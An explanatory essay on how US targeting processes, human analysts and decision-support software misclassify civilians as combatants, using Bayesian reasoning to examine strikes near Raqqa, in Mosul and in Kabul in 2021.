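# Misread sensor data in lethal targeting: how civilians are classified as combatants by people, by software and by combined sensors

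## How does a sensor reading become a decision to strike?

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack and with which weapon. Armed forces do much of it at a distance, using drone video, radar, intercepted signals and database records, and they sometimes kill civilians whose ordinary behaviour looked hostile on a screen. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) uses the US military's own confidential reviews to document many such deaths in the air war against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria. An American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 also killed ten members of one family. In those cases, people misread the video. Software now does part of that reading, and it can make mistakes at many of the same points.

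One of Khan's cases shows the whole process. In February 2017 a family of four was driving through the Wadi Hajar district of West Mosul in a blue Opel Astra, because ISIS had ordered residents to leave. American forces had received a report of a car bomb in the district. An air-support coordinator scanning a surveillance feed picked out the Opel, and the strike that followed killed seven people.

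### What the attacker has to go on

Full-motion video from a drone or aircraft, in daylight colour or infrared, shows shapes and movement. Radar gives position and speed, even at night and through cloud. An intercepted signal can place a phone in a street or reveal what somebody said on it, but it does not prove who was holding the phone. Informants and allied troops report what they saw, or what others told them. The regional commands of the US armed forces also keep databases of possible targets and no-strike lists of places such as schools and hospitals.

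### From detection to weapon release

American forces divide the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The most detailed public accounts are the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. The joint version is out of date. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, the Pentagon revised it in 2024 and again in April 2026, and neither revision is public.

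The first step is *find*, in which an analyst or a program picks something out of everything a camera records. Commanders set the criteria in advance, and the U.S. Air Force advises them not to send out sensors without an idea of what they may collect. This makes sense when drones are scarce, but it also means that the person at the screen is usually looking for something in particular. The report in Mosul described a dark, heavily armoured vehicle, but the coordinator saw a car that he took to be green, with windows that seemed covered and no sign of armour.

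In the *fix* step, staff point more sensors at the object to establish where and what it is. Somebody classifies it as a car, a lorry or a man carrying a tube, and somebody links it to other intelligence, such as an informant's report or a file on the house where it stopped. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "correlation and fusing of data". The result is positive identification, which is the attacker's judgement that a person or object is a lawful target, made to a required level of certainty. In the war against ISIS, the officer who approved a strike needed "reasonable certainty" that the target performed a function for the enemy. The coordinator in Mosul positively identified the Opel as a car bomb. He did the same for a white car close behind it, which was carrying the driver's brother and his family.

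To *track* the object, an analyst or a program attributes a series of readings to one moving thing. This series is called a track, and in practice it often begins at the first detection. If a car goes under a bridge, whoever is following it has to decide whether the car that comes out is the same one. If the track is broken, the Joint Chiefs expect staff to repeat the fix step and possibly the find step. The two cars in Mosul drove away from the front line and stopped at a junction where several people stood on a covered stretch of pavement. The driver of the Opel got out and joined them.

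During the *target* step, operations staff check the object against the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement. The rules of engagement are directives on when, where, how and against whom a military may use force (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The staff also estimate the likely harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. A legal review was the last official hurdle in the strike cells, the remote operations centres that directed most of the air war. The crew then receives the order to *engage*, though a pilot can still abort if a civilian walks into the area. During the *assess* step, the military checks what the weapon did.

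Much of this passes through typed messages. Khan reproduces a chat from another Mosul strike, in which the aircrew reports a "slant", the count of men, women and children at the target, and the words "cleared hot" give permission to fire. An officer who relies on the chat knows only what somebody typed. The footage of the junction in Wadi Hajar showed people on the pavement, but nobody mentioned them in the chat before the strike. The military later reviewed the footage and found no evidence of a car bomb. The Opel had no heavy armour, and no second explosion followed the hit.

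### Planned strikes and targets that appear during an operation

For a planned ("deliberate") strike, the same steps take days or longer. American planners normally work 72 to 96 hours ahead. In the war against ISIS, surveillance aircraft often filmed such a target for weeks or months. Several working groups examined it, and a computer model estimated the civilian toll from the population density, the type of building and the weapon. Once the commander approves the mission, the authority to fire normally passes to the crew.

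A "dynamic" strike deals with a target that appears, or becomes important, too late for that day's plan. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting*, an older text, warns against equating dynamic targets with moving ones, because planners can schedule a strike on a lorry and an unplanned strike can hit a house. Dynamic strikes differ from planned ones in the time available. Staff may have only minutes, so the Air Force recommends that they carry out the steps in parallel and that authority to engage go to whichever command post has the best information. A single armed drone can perform every step from finding the target to engaging it, with a much shorter approval process. Strike cells under pressure were more likely to rely on an impromptu look at the video.

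Dynamic strikes made up the overwhelming majority of the air campaign against ISIS. *Civilian Casualties*, by the group Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently, reports that the research organisation RAND found the same in the battle for Raqqa, where fighters on the ground often called in the strikes.

The timing of identification also differs between planned and dynamic strikes. Italy, in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), placed positive identification in the fix step, during execution, for dynamic strikes only. In a planned strike, staff identify the target before the aircraft takes off, and the crew's task is to confirm the identification. Staff have more time to notice a mistake, but the situation can also change in that time. The extra time did not obviously help in the cases that Khan investigated on the ground, where misidentification turned up just as often in strikes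 planned far in advance. Those sites were not a random sample, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### Three degrees of automation

No step up to weapon release strictly requires a person, and armed forces divide the work between people and software in different ways. Three arrangements are relevant here, though real systems mix them.

| Step | Analysts watching video | Decision-support system | Weapon that selects its own target |
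|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An analyst notices a vehicle | Software marks the vehicles it finds | Software in the weapon system finds a vehicle |
| Track | An analyst follows it by eye | Software joins successive detections | Software joins successive detections |
| Classification | An analyst names the object | A classifier assigns a class and a score | A classifier assigns a class and a score |
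| Link to other intelligence | Staff compare reports and files | Software matches sources and may rank the result | People mostly do this before launch |
| Positive identification | An officer judges | An officer judges with the software's output in view | People decide beforehand which objects count; software applies the rule |
| Weapon release | An officer approves, a crew fires | An officer approves, a crew fires | The weapon attacks without further approval |

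A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes intelligence processing from target nomination, two uses that discussions of "military AI" tend to conflate. Its example of intelligence processing is MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir. The system collects data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts. Vision models detect and track vehicles and buildings, while language models search text for hostile actors and their locations. Palantir also claims that the system can alert users automatically when conditions they have set are met, though the paper cautions that journalists often repeat the firm's marketing without scrutiny. Human analysts used to do all of this sorting. When software does it, the officer still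 decides about each vehicle, but only from those the software has selected. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can further weaken the officer's role.

The third arrangement is harder to define. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a drone that normally confirms a target through its own image classifier, a human operator and outside intelligence. If an enemy jams its communications, only the classifier is left. Devitt argues that this might not be enough to justify an attack, and that the drone may have to withdraw.

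Written American doctrine is moving towards more automation. NDTV reports that humans initiate actions at present, but that the April 2026 revision describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI tools do not autonomously select or strike targets.

### What an object is, and what status it has

The coordinator in Mosul correctly saw a car but wrongly took it for a bomb, and the video could not have shown him whether it was. Every identification involves two judgements. The first is what the object is, such as a man, a motorcycle or a building with a walled yard. The second is its status, such as whether the man is a fighter or a civilian, or whether the building is a headquarters or a home. A camera can show the object, but somebody has to infer its status, which depends on things like membership, intention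 and use.

American doctrine does not clearly separate identifying an object from judging its status or intent. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels of combat identification, which are whether something is friend, foe or neutral, what type of platform it is, and, where possible, what it intends. Only the platform type is a question about the object itself. The techniques that the Joint Chiefs list for positive identification include visual recognition, electronic signals, transponders that answer a friendly query, and "other physics-based identification techniques". These work well for telling a friendly jet from an enemy one, but a family car has no transponder to identify its passengers as civilians.

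A combatant can also look like a civilian. Devitt retells former US soldier Paul Scharre's story of a little girl in Afghanistan who herded goats around his sniper team and radioed its position to the Taliban. On video she would have looked like a child with goats. Scharre regards her as a combatant whom the law might have allowed his team to shoot, but the team did not shoot her.

To judge whether people seen by a sensor are combatants, analysts use signatures, which are sets of observable behaviours that they treat as signs of hostile status. They may also build a pattern of life, a record of someone's movements and habits over time. In one of Khan's cases, analysts mistook men riding motorcycles "in formation" for the signature of an imminent attack. Khan found repeated signs of confirmation bias in the military's records, meaning the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that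 support what one already believes.

### How much one behaviour proves

Whether a signature is any good depends on two numbers: how often fighters show the behaviour, and how often civilians do. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

odds after the observation = likelihood ratio × odds before it

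In symbols, with *C* for "this driver is a bomb courier" and *E* for the observed behaviour:

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

In an invented example, 80% of bomb couriers avoid the main road, and so do 40% of ordinary drivers. The likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2. If there is one courier for every 1,000 ordinary drivers, the odds that a given driver is a courier start at 1 to 1,000, and seeing him avoid the main road raises them to 2 to 1,000. Among 10 couriers and 10,000 ordinary drivers, 8 couriers and 4,000 ordinary drivers avoid the main road, so an analyst who treats the behaviour as proof is wrong 500 times for every time he is right. Reaching roughly even odds would take ten independent clues of this strength, and clues from the same stretch of video are seldom independent.

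The starting odds are not always this poor. A reliable informant can raise them a great deal, and some behaviour is close to conclusive. Firing a rifle at advancing troops has a very high ratio because hardly any civilian does it. An observation that fits fighters and civilians equally well has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Devitt's example is a person receiving help from Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that treats both.

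Looking only at the 80% is an easy mistake. Devitt borrows a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick that guards against it: would the observer still hold the belief if it were false? She applies the test to the belief that someone is a civilian, but it works equally well for the belief that a car is a bomb. In Mosul, the strength of covered windows as evidence of a car bomb depended on how many families' cars in the district also had them.

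### What the law asks of the attacker

The law of armed conflict starts from the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell fighters and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. A civilian loses this protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Schmitt (2026) writes in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that civilian infrastructure becomes a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Both rules depend on the target's status, which no sensor records.

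Attackers must also take feasible precautions to verify that a target is a military objective. What is feasible depends on the time and sensors available, so staff planning a strike in advance must do more to verify the target than a strike cell supporting troops under fire.

If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the attacker to treat that person as one. The protocol has 177 states parties, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, and the United States is not one of them. In July 2023, however, the U.S. Department of Defense updated its Law of War Manual to recognise a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. According to a footnote, this does not bring courtroom rules of evidence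 into combat. Voss (2023) argues in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* that the update significantly changes the department's interpretation of the law but creates confusion about how to apply it.

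## What did analysts misread in the strikes around Raqqa?

In 2017, analysts watching a surveillance feed in Syria saw men riding motorcycles "in formation" and mistook this for the "signature" of an imminent attack. Khan found the case among the coalition's credibility assessments, the internal reviews in which officers decide whether a strike more likely than not harmed civilians. Several other assessments in her archive describe strikes in and around Raqqa in which people misread the images. None of the published accounts attributes these errors to software.

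### The motorcycles

Khan links the phrase to a file named c-6-4-17-syria, which suggests a strike in Syria on or about 4 June 2017. Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths from air strikes, recorded one north of Raqqa on that date. The coalition had reported the incident without an outside complaint, and in November 2017 it acknowledged that four civilians had died. This strike is probably the motorcycle case, but only the date and country connect the two records, and some of Khan's other dates are a day off the ones in the file names.

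The coalition said the strike "engaged a Daesh tactical unit" (Daesh is an Arabic name for ISIS). Neither its statement nor Khan's article describes the riders as trainees. If the match is right, the coalition classified the riders as a "tactical unit", a loose term given that it reported hitting nine such units near Raqqa on 4 and 5 June alone. Its statement on the four deaths does not mention motorcycles or explain why the civilians died, so a reader in 2017 would probably have pictured four bystanders too close to a group of fighters.

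The formation probably proved little, because people who ride along the same road at the same time are always in some sort of formation. ISIS fighters used motorcycles, and Khan describes a strike on one of them near Mosul University in June 2016. But civilians used them too, and the coalition knew it. Khan's request for the files, *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2018), lists 167 incidents in the coalition's own words. They include at least four strikes in Syria between July 2015 and May 2016 that killed or injured civilians when a motorcycle came too close. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that anyone compared how often fighters and civilians ride in groups.

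### Where the cases come from

Khan began requesting the assessments under the US Freedom of Information Act in March 2017 and sued when the military did not supply them. By the end of 2021 she had 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments, covering strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of these cases credible. Fewer than 20 assessments had been public before. Hundreds are now online in The New York Times' *The Civilian Casualty Files*.

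*"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes how officers compile a typical file. They summarise the allegation, look for strikes that might match it, and then draw on the intelligence behind the target, the estimate of civilian casualties made beforehand, any video, and the strike team's chat logs. A good file therefore preserves two readings of the scene, one from before the strike and one from after it. Many files contain much less, with attachments missing and passages blacked out.

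The coalition's public summaries were usually a sentence long. They gave the date, place, type of target and number of dead, but rarely the reason for a mistake.

### The cotton gin

On 20 November 2016, a Special Operations task force was looking for a reported ISIS explosives factory in a village north of Raqqa. Its operators saw "white bags" in a walled compound and assessed the contents as ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can also be used in homemade explosives. Two trucks with a dozen men left the compound, stopped at several ISIS checkpoints, drove to a building "associated with previous ISIS activity" and came back.

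The task force hit one of the trucks. The operators saw what they took for secondary explosions, which occur when a weapon sets off explosives at the target. They received approval to strike three buildings based on those blasts and the white bags. Two people ran from the westernmost building, and the task force again struck that building and another.

A review began after online reports that a strike in the area had killed nine civilians and injured more than a dozen. The reviewers contradicted nearly all of the original intelligence. Analysts who examined scans of the compound found no ammonium nitrate. The truck was close to a building when the weapon hit it, and the blast reflecting off the building looked like a second explosion. One of the two people running away was a child. A six-month sequence of images showed that the compound was "more likely a cotton gin", a facility that separates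 cotton fibre from seeds.

The assessment's title, as Hathaway and Khan cite it, dates the strike to 21 November 2015, but their own text and Khan's article give November 2016. The later year is almost certainly right, because the assessment dates from 22 December 2016 and the coalition's public summaries include a strike near Al-Salahiyah on 21 November 2016 with the same official toll of two dead. The toll is less certain, since a caption in Khan's article gives nine.

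If the reviewers finished a month after the strike, about five of the six months of imagery must have been taken before it. It is unknown whether the task force could have retrieved those images in time, but in principle someone could have noticed before the strike that activity at the compound looked like that of a cotton gin.

The operators relied instead on weak evidence. Many farms and workshops keep white bags. The stops at checkpoints were even weaker evidence, because an innocent truck would also have to stop at them in territory that ISIS controlled. The operators' conclusion depended mostly on the apparent second blast.

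A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it can matter to mistake a reflection for a second blast. Suppose the original report made an explosives factory as likely as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. If nine in ten such factories have white bags in the yard, and so do six in ten ordinary compounds, the bags raise the odds to 1.5 to 1. The checkpoints don't change them. Suppose also that a truck from a factory would be carrying explosives, and that hitting such a truck produces a second blast 80% of the time, while hitting any other truck produces one, or something that looks like one, 20% of the time. An apparent second blast then multiplies the odds by four, to 6 to 1 in favour of a factory, while the absence of one divides them by four, to nearly 3 to 1 against. With these numbers, an operator who recognised the reflection would have had a reason to call off the strikes on the buildings.

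The task force still defended its choice of target, on the grounds that, according to one press article, three-quarters of the country's cotton output was in ISIS hands. Whether or not that is a good argument about enemy revenue, it differs from the one used to get the strike approved. The reviewers recommended against a full investigation because they thought it would not "illuminate any new information or lessons learned".

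### Six hours of watching

On 7 December 2016 the coalition struck a building in Raqqa after observing it for six hours. Its forces had judged that the people there were carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests, which soldiers use to carry ammunition. Airwars (2023), whose researchers coded and reviewed the declassified assessments, reports that this judgment was wrong and that the strike killed at least seven civilians.

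In the Raqqa building, the coalition saw equipment that was not there, whereas north of Raqqa analysts correctly identified motorcycles but misinterpreted them. There was no tactical vest in the building, though the reasoning from vest to fighter was sound enough. Few civilians wear such vests, so an analyst who sees one is right to become much more suspicious.

Six hours of observation can help correct such an impression only if the view improves. If the camera has not changed, a shape that was too blurred to identify in the first hour is no sharper in the sixth.

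The coalition's public summary included none of this. It described "a compound occupied by ISIL fighters" (ISIL is another name for ISIS) and seven civilians in the buildings. It did say the allegation came from social media.

### A fast car and a heavy object

The other two cases involve a single observation each. On 11 May 2017 the coalition struck a vehicle because of its speed. U.S. Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, admitted in August that the strike had killed two civilians. The assessment, released more than three years later, shows that officials who watched footage of the aftermath quickly identified both of the dead as children. Airwars does not give the location or say who else was in the vehicle.

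Both fighters and families fleeing bombing have reasons to drive fast. The speed might have been stronger evidence if analysts had known how fast other traffic on that road was going, but Airwars does not report that they did.

On 12 or 13 November 2015 (sources differ), American forces saw a man in Ramadi, Iraq, dragging an "unknown heavy object" into what they had identified as an ISIS "defensive fighting position", and struck the building. Analysts at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar later reviewed the 17 minutes of grainy footage that preceded the strike, this time on a 62-inch high-definition television. The object was "a person of small stature", about as tall as a child standing next to an adult, and the child died in the strike.

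The reviewers had a bigger screen than the strike team. They were also looking for a possible civilian, whereas the strike team was watching an enemy position. It is impossible to tell from the accounts which difference mattered more.

Hathaway and Khan found several assessments in which the military had failed to tell children from inanimate objects. After a strike in Manbij, in northern Syria, in July 2016, two men fled the site, one carrying a larger object and the other a smaller one. Analysts later concluded that the objects may have been a child and an infant. In its documents, the military acknowledged dead or injured children in 27% of the credible incidents, while children were killed or injured in 62% of the cases that Khan investigated on the ground.

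### From suspicion to identification

In most of these cases, the analysts started with a belief about the place. The task force was looking for a factory because somebody had reported one. In Ramadi, the building already counted as an enemy position when the man dragged something towards it. Staff then interpreted ambiguous acts, such as moving a sack or stopping at a checkpoint, according to that belief. As far as the published accounts show, nobody estimated how often civilians did the same things. At the cotton gin, the result of the first strike was taken as proof that the suspicion was right, as was the blast after the Kabul strike at first.

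Analysts also sometimes discounted evidence that should have made them less suspicious. In September 2015 the coalition struck two homes in Mosul that it had taken for an ISIS coordination centre, killing four civilians and injuring two. Analysts had seen up to seven men outside a villa. Some of the men opened and closed a gate for arriving cars, which the analysts interpreted as "some access control". The analysts had seen no weapons, but according to the assessment this "would not have been considered unusual", because ISIS avoided showing its weapons in the open.

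If ISIS hides its weapons, not seeing any is only weak evidence that a house belongs to a family. It is still evidence, because weapons are visible at some headquarters but at almost no family homes. Analysts treated supposed weapons at the building in Raqqa as a reason to strike, but in Mosul they gave no weight to seeing none. If they apply both rules to the same house, nothing they observe about weapons can count as evidence that it is civilian.

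The same assessment concedes that more video might have revealed women and domestic activity. No one could check this because an equipment error left no recording.

Khan argues that misidentification in these files appears to come more from confirmation bias than from confusion. The cotton gin case fits that explanation very well. The case of the tactical vests is less clear, because an analyst with no expectations might also have misread a poor picture. The published account of the car in May 2017 includes too little about what the analysts believed beforehand to decide whether the explanation fits.

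The archive consists of strikes after which somebody alleged or noticed civilian harm. It has no comparable set of cases in which the people in a fast car or a group of motorcyclists really were fighters, so nobody can use it to work out how often a given signature was right. Even a reliable signature could have produced these cases. The military had the footage to find out how reliable the signatures were, but it did not study the assessments as a group. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, tried to do so for a 2018 study by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but he told Khan that almost all of his findings were cut from the report.

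### Four per cent or seventeen

Hathaway and Khan use "misidentification" for cases in which military personnel mistook civilians for combatants, often because they saw hostile intent in relatively ordinary actions. According to the Pentagon's records, misidentification occurred in only 4% of cases, which would be about nine of the 216 that the military deemed credible.

Khan's reporting on the ground produced a much higher figure, with misidentification a major factor in 17% of incidents at the sites visited. Those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. Between late 2016 and June 2021, The New York Times visited the sites of 60 incidents in Iraq and Syria that the military had judged credible, and of about three dozen more that it had rejected or not yet assessed. In 35 of the credible cases, the paper found both the exact point of impact and surviving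 witnesses. Its reporters toured the wreckage at those sites, collected photographs and video, and checked deaths against certificates, identity papers and hospital records.

The two percentages measure slightly different things. One comes from the military's account of its own strikes, and the other from a journalist's judgement about a much smaller, non-random group of them. Khan does not say whether the 17% refers to all the sites or only to the 35 with the fullest evidence. It would be six strikes out of 35 or ten out of 60, so reclassifying a couple of cases would change the percentage noticeably.

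Even so, 4% is probably too low. When analysts mistake a man for a fighter and he is killed, his death is recorded as a fighter's until somebody who knew him says otherwise. This error is harder to detect than a pedestrian walking into view after the weapon is on its way, which the strike team can see. The Intercept's *Coalition Airstrikes in Raqqa Killed at Least 1,600 Civilians* (2019) reports that, across the campaign, American personnel hardly ever interviewed witnesses and tended to concede only the deaths that their own feeds showed.

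Lewis and a colleague had warned of this inside the Pentagon. In a dissenting footnote to the 2018 study, they cited research that found misidentification was one of the two leading causes of civilian casualties in American operations. They wrote that one should expect "a systematic undercounting of misidentifications" with so few troops on the ground to check.

A strike in East Mosul shows how civilian deaths could stay out of the statistics. In January 2017 the coalition hit what it had identified as a headquarters for foreign ISIS fighters. The strike destroyed three civilian homes and killed 16 people, but left three ISIS buildings down the street untouched. Officers reviewed 82 seconds of footage from after the strike, saw no dead civilians and ruled the allegation of civilian deaths not credible. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of follow-up by the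 newspaper.

The categories are also less distinct than the percentages suggest. In July 2016, at the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, a task force reported ISIS fighters travelling in pickup trucks to three "staging areas" and bombed the sites, confident of killing 85 fighters. Khan found that the targets were houses where villagers had been spending their nights, and that more than 120 villagers died. She discusses Tokhar as a failure to detect civilians, but it is at least as reasonable to call it a misidentification, since the task force mistook farmhouses for military positions. Counting those deaths as misidentification would change the percentages considerably.

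### The fog of war

Captain Bill Urban, the spokesman for Central Command, responded to Khan's findings by saying that when staff face credible threats and have little time, "the fog of war can lead to decisions that tragically result in civilian harm". He also said that ISIS based itself among civilians, used them as shields and did not appear in large formations. He added that an honest mistake made on the best available information was not in itself a reason for discipline.

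RAND reports that most strikes in the battle for Raqqa were dynamic and that drones to watch the targets were in short supply. Airwars reports that in August 2017 a bomb, missile or shell hit the city every eight minutes on average. In September the coalition fired some 4,570 munitions at Raqqa, although ISIS never held more than a quarter of the city that month. Amnesty International and Airwars later counted at least 1,600 civilian deaths, more than ten times the American figure. It is unknown how many of those people died because someone mistook them for fighters.

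The fog of war only partly explains the cases above, though. The strikes on the cotton gin and the building with the supposed vests took place at the end of 2016, and the motorcycle strike probably in early June 2017, so all three came before the heaviest bombardment. The coalition had six hours to look at the building. At the cotton gin, the task force had enough time to follow two trucks on a round trip and then seek approval for further strikes. Misidentification was also just as common among the planned strikes in Khan's sample, which is hard to explain if time pressure was the main cause.

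Urban's remark about large formations also gives reason to doubt the signatures. If ISIS fighters took care to look like everyone else, behaviour they shared with everyone else, such as riding motorcycles in a group or driving fast, could not single them out. Such behaviour becomes less informative as the enemy gets better at blending in.

Hathaway and Khan argue that such deaths are not simply unavoidable, and that some of the errors were the predictable result of a system that did too little to learn from them. The files support this, at least on how the errors were followed up. Khan found no conclusion of wrongdoing in any of the records, and only one "possible violation" of the rules of engagement, which arose from a breach of the procedure for identifying a target. Urban accepted part of the criticism, telling Khan that "confirmation bias is a real concern" and that there was "more work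 to do on this".

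## How was an aid worker's car taken for a car bomb in Kabul?

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul and killed ten people. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International (NEI), an American aid organisation. Analysts had followed his car for about eight hours. American officials defended the strike for 19 days before admitting he was harmless. The public knows more about the reasoning behind this strike than behind most of the strikes around Raqqa, because officials explained much of it in press briefings.

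### Eight hours on 29 August

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of ISIS, had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghan civilians at Kabul airport, where US forces were evacuating people in the last days of their withdrawal. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of U.S. Central Command, said in a briefing on 17 September that officers had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Some of it agreed with the drone footage and some conflicted with it. A recurring detail was that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla in its next attack.

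Other intelligence led officers to believe that ISIS-K planners were working from a compound in the city. On the morning of the 29th, the officers put as many as six Reaper drones over it. McKenzie gave the following account of the day, in Kabul time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | A white Corolla arrives at the suspected compound. Two men get out and receive a bag from a man there. |
| 9:05 | The car picks up a third man, who is carrying a bag. |
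| 9:35 | The three men enter a compound that includes an NEI office. |
| 11:19 | They unload bags and jugs from the boot, and leave three minutes later. |
| 12:11 p.m. | The car stops at an office building, where it stays until 1:27. |
| 2:00 | It returns to the NEI compound. Several men load the boot, and the car leaves at 3:47 with four men inside. |
| 4:11 to 4:39 | The driver drops off his three passengers one at a time. |
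| 4:51 | He backs into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. |
| 4:53 | A Hellfire missile hits the car. |

The strike cell attacked while the car was stationary because it thought this would reduce the risk to civilians. It also set the missile to detonate inside the car. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2021) lists the dead as Ahmadi, his sons Zamir (20), Faisal (16) and Farzad (10), his cousin Naser (30), and five children aged two to seven.

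That day Captain Urban of Central Command said that "significant secondary explosions" indicated a substantial amount of explosives in the car. On 1 September General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous" and said that it had killed an ISIS facilitator. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports both statements. The New York Times identified Ahmadi about a week before McKenzie's briefing, at which McKenzie called the strike a mistake, apologised and said that the dead were unlikely to have had any link to ISIS-K. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said in a statement quoted by Good Morning America that Ahmadi had no connection to the group and that his activities on the day of the strike were "completely harmless".

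### What the analysts saw and what they made of it

The interpretations in the table below come from McKenzie; from Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who reviewed the strike that autumn; and from interviews in Central Command's investigation, which Airwars quotes. Most of the innocent explanations come from Airwars and from Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, a critique by a former official who had worked with drone crews.

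| Observation | The strike cell's reading | The true or most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla stops at the suspected compound | The car in the threat reports has come to meet ISIS-K planners | Ahmadi was on his way to work in the most common kind of car in Afghanistan |
| A man hands over a computer bag | The airport bombers had used a computer bag | His boss gave him a laptop bag |
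| Men load containers into the boot | The containers hold explosives | They held water |
| The driver loads "carefully" and "gingerly" | The cargo is dangerous | He handled water containers like this on ordinary working days |
| The car makes many stops across the city | This is how a militant drives | Ahmadi was running errands and giving lifts |
| A man walks up to the parked car | He is a co-conspirator | He was Ahmadi's cousin, a former contractor for the US military |
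| A large fireball follows the impact | The car was full of explosives | Gas from a propane tank behind the car probably caught fire |

The men probably received the bag during the stop. McKenzie says they were given a bag at the suspected compound, and Air & Space Forces Magazine also links the computer bag to a suspected ISIS location. If this was the bag that came from Ahmadi's boss, the man analysts took for an ISIS-K contact was also an aid worker. Just Security writes that Ahmadi was taking the water home, where the supply was unreliable, whereas Airwars describes it as part of his work distributing aid.

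The fireball after the strike helped convince officials that they had been right to fire. A service member told Central Command's investigators that the explosions were "massive", and McKenzie said they were much larger than a Hellfire should produce. His first investigators thought it possible or probable that something in or near the car had added to the blast, either explosives or the car's fuel tank. Later analysis pointed to the propane tank, though it could not rule out a small quantity of explosives.

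The fireball was weak evidence of a car bomb because a gas tank can also produce one. The damage nearby was better evidence. Within days, civilian experts told The Washington Post and The New York Times that the missile had caused the only significant explosion, since the surrounding structures were intact and nearby trees still had some of their leaves. Operators had made a similar mistake at the cotton gin north of Raqqa.

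### Why ordinary acts looked like mounting evidence

McKenzie told reporters that over the course of a day "you begin to build probabilities", and that the "cumulative force" of the intelligence led to the strike. Combining clues this way is sound if the likelihood ratios are right and the clues are independent.

Suppose the stop at the compound made the odds 1 to 10 that this was the bomb car. (All the numbers here are invented.) The analysts then see five things: a bag changes hands, men load containers, they load them with care, the car makes many stops, and the passengers get out one by one. Suppose a bomber would do each of these things nine times in ten, and a man who drives for his job would do it three times in four. The likelihood ratio of each is then 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, and the five together give:

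$$\frac{1}{10} \times 1.2^5 \approx \frac{1}{4}$$

After a whole day of apparently suspicious behaviour, the car would still be four times as likely to be harmless as to be a bomb.

An analyst who asks only whether each act fits a bomb plot, and not how often other drivers do the same, overrates the evidence. All five acts fit, and nine in ten sounds like strong support. If he treats each act as doubling the odds, the five together multiply them by 32, to more than 3 to 1 that the car is a bomb. The ratio for each act should be 1.2, and the small error of using 2 instead compounds across all five.

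Even the factor of 2.5 is too high, because the clues are not independent. A man who transports water for a living loads containers, handles them carefully and stops in several places. All three observations follow from his making deliveries, so they should count as one clue. That leaves three clues in total and a factor of about 1.7.

So many intelligence reports would also have produced coincidences. Sixty reports in 36 hours is one every 36 minutes, or about 13 during the hours that analysts followed the Corolla, if they arrived evenly. If each had a one-in-ten chance of matching what an innocent driver was doing at the time, the chance of at least one match was 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%. At about the time the men unloaded bags and jugs at the NEI compound, at 11:20 on a Sunday morning, US forces did receive a matching report, that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies.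 The strike cell probably found this quite persuasive, even though many people in Kabul were unloading things at that hour.

In at least one case, the analysts also seem to have treated their own suspicion as evidence. McKenzie said the men loaded the boot with items "assessed at the time to be explosives". The camera could show containers but not their contents, so the analysts presumably thought of explosives because they already suspected the car. They may then have taken the "explosives" as a further reason to suspect it.

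Some of the day's observations should have made a car bomb seem less likely. The car spent about three and a half hours at an aid organisation's office, an unlikely place to prepare a bomb, but the strike cell apparently did not know what the building was. Ahmadi, the driver, also dropped off all his passengers before he drove to the courtyard of his home. McKenzie stressed that this was the closest the car had come to the airport all day. That would be alarming if the driver were a bomber, but Ahmadi lived three kilometres from the airport and was going home after work.

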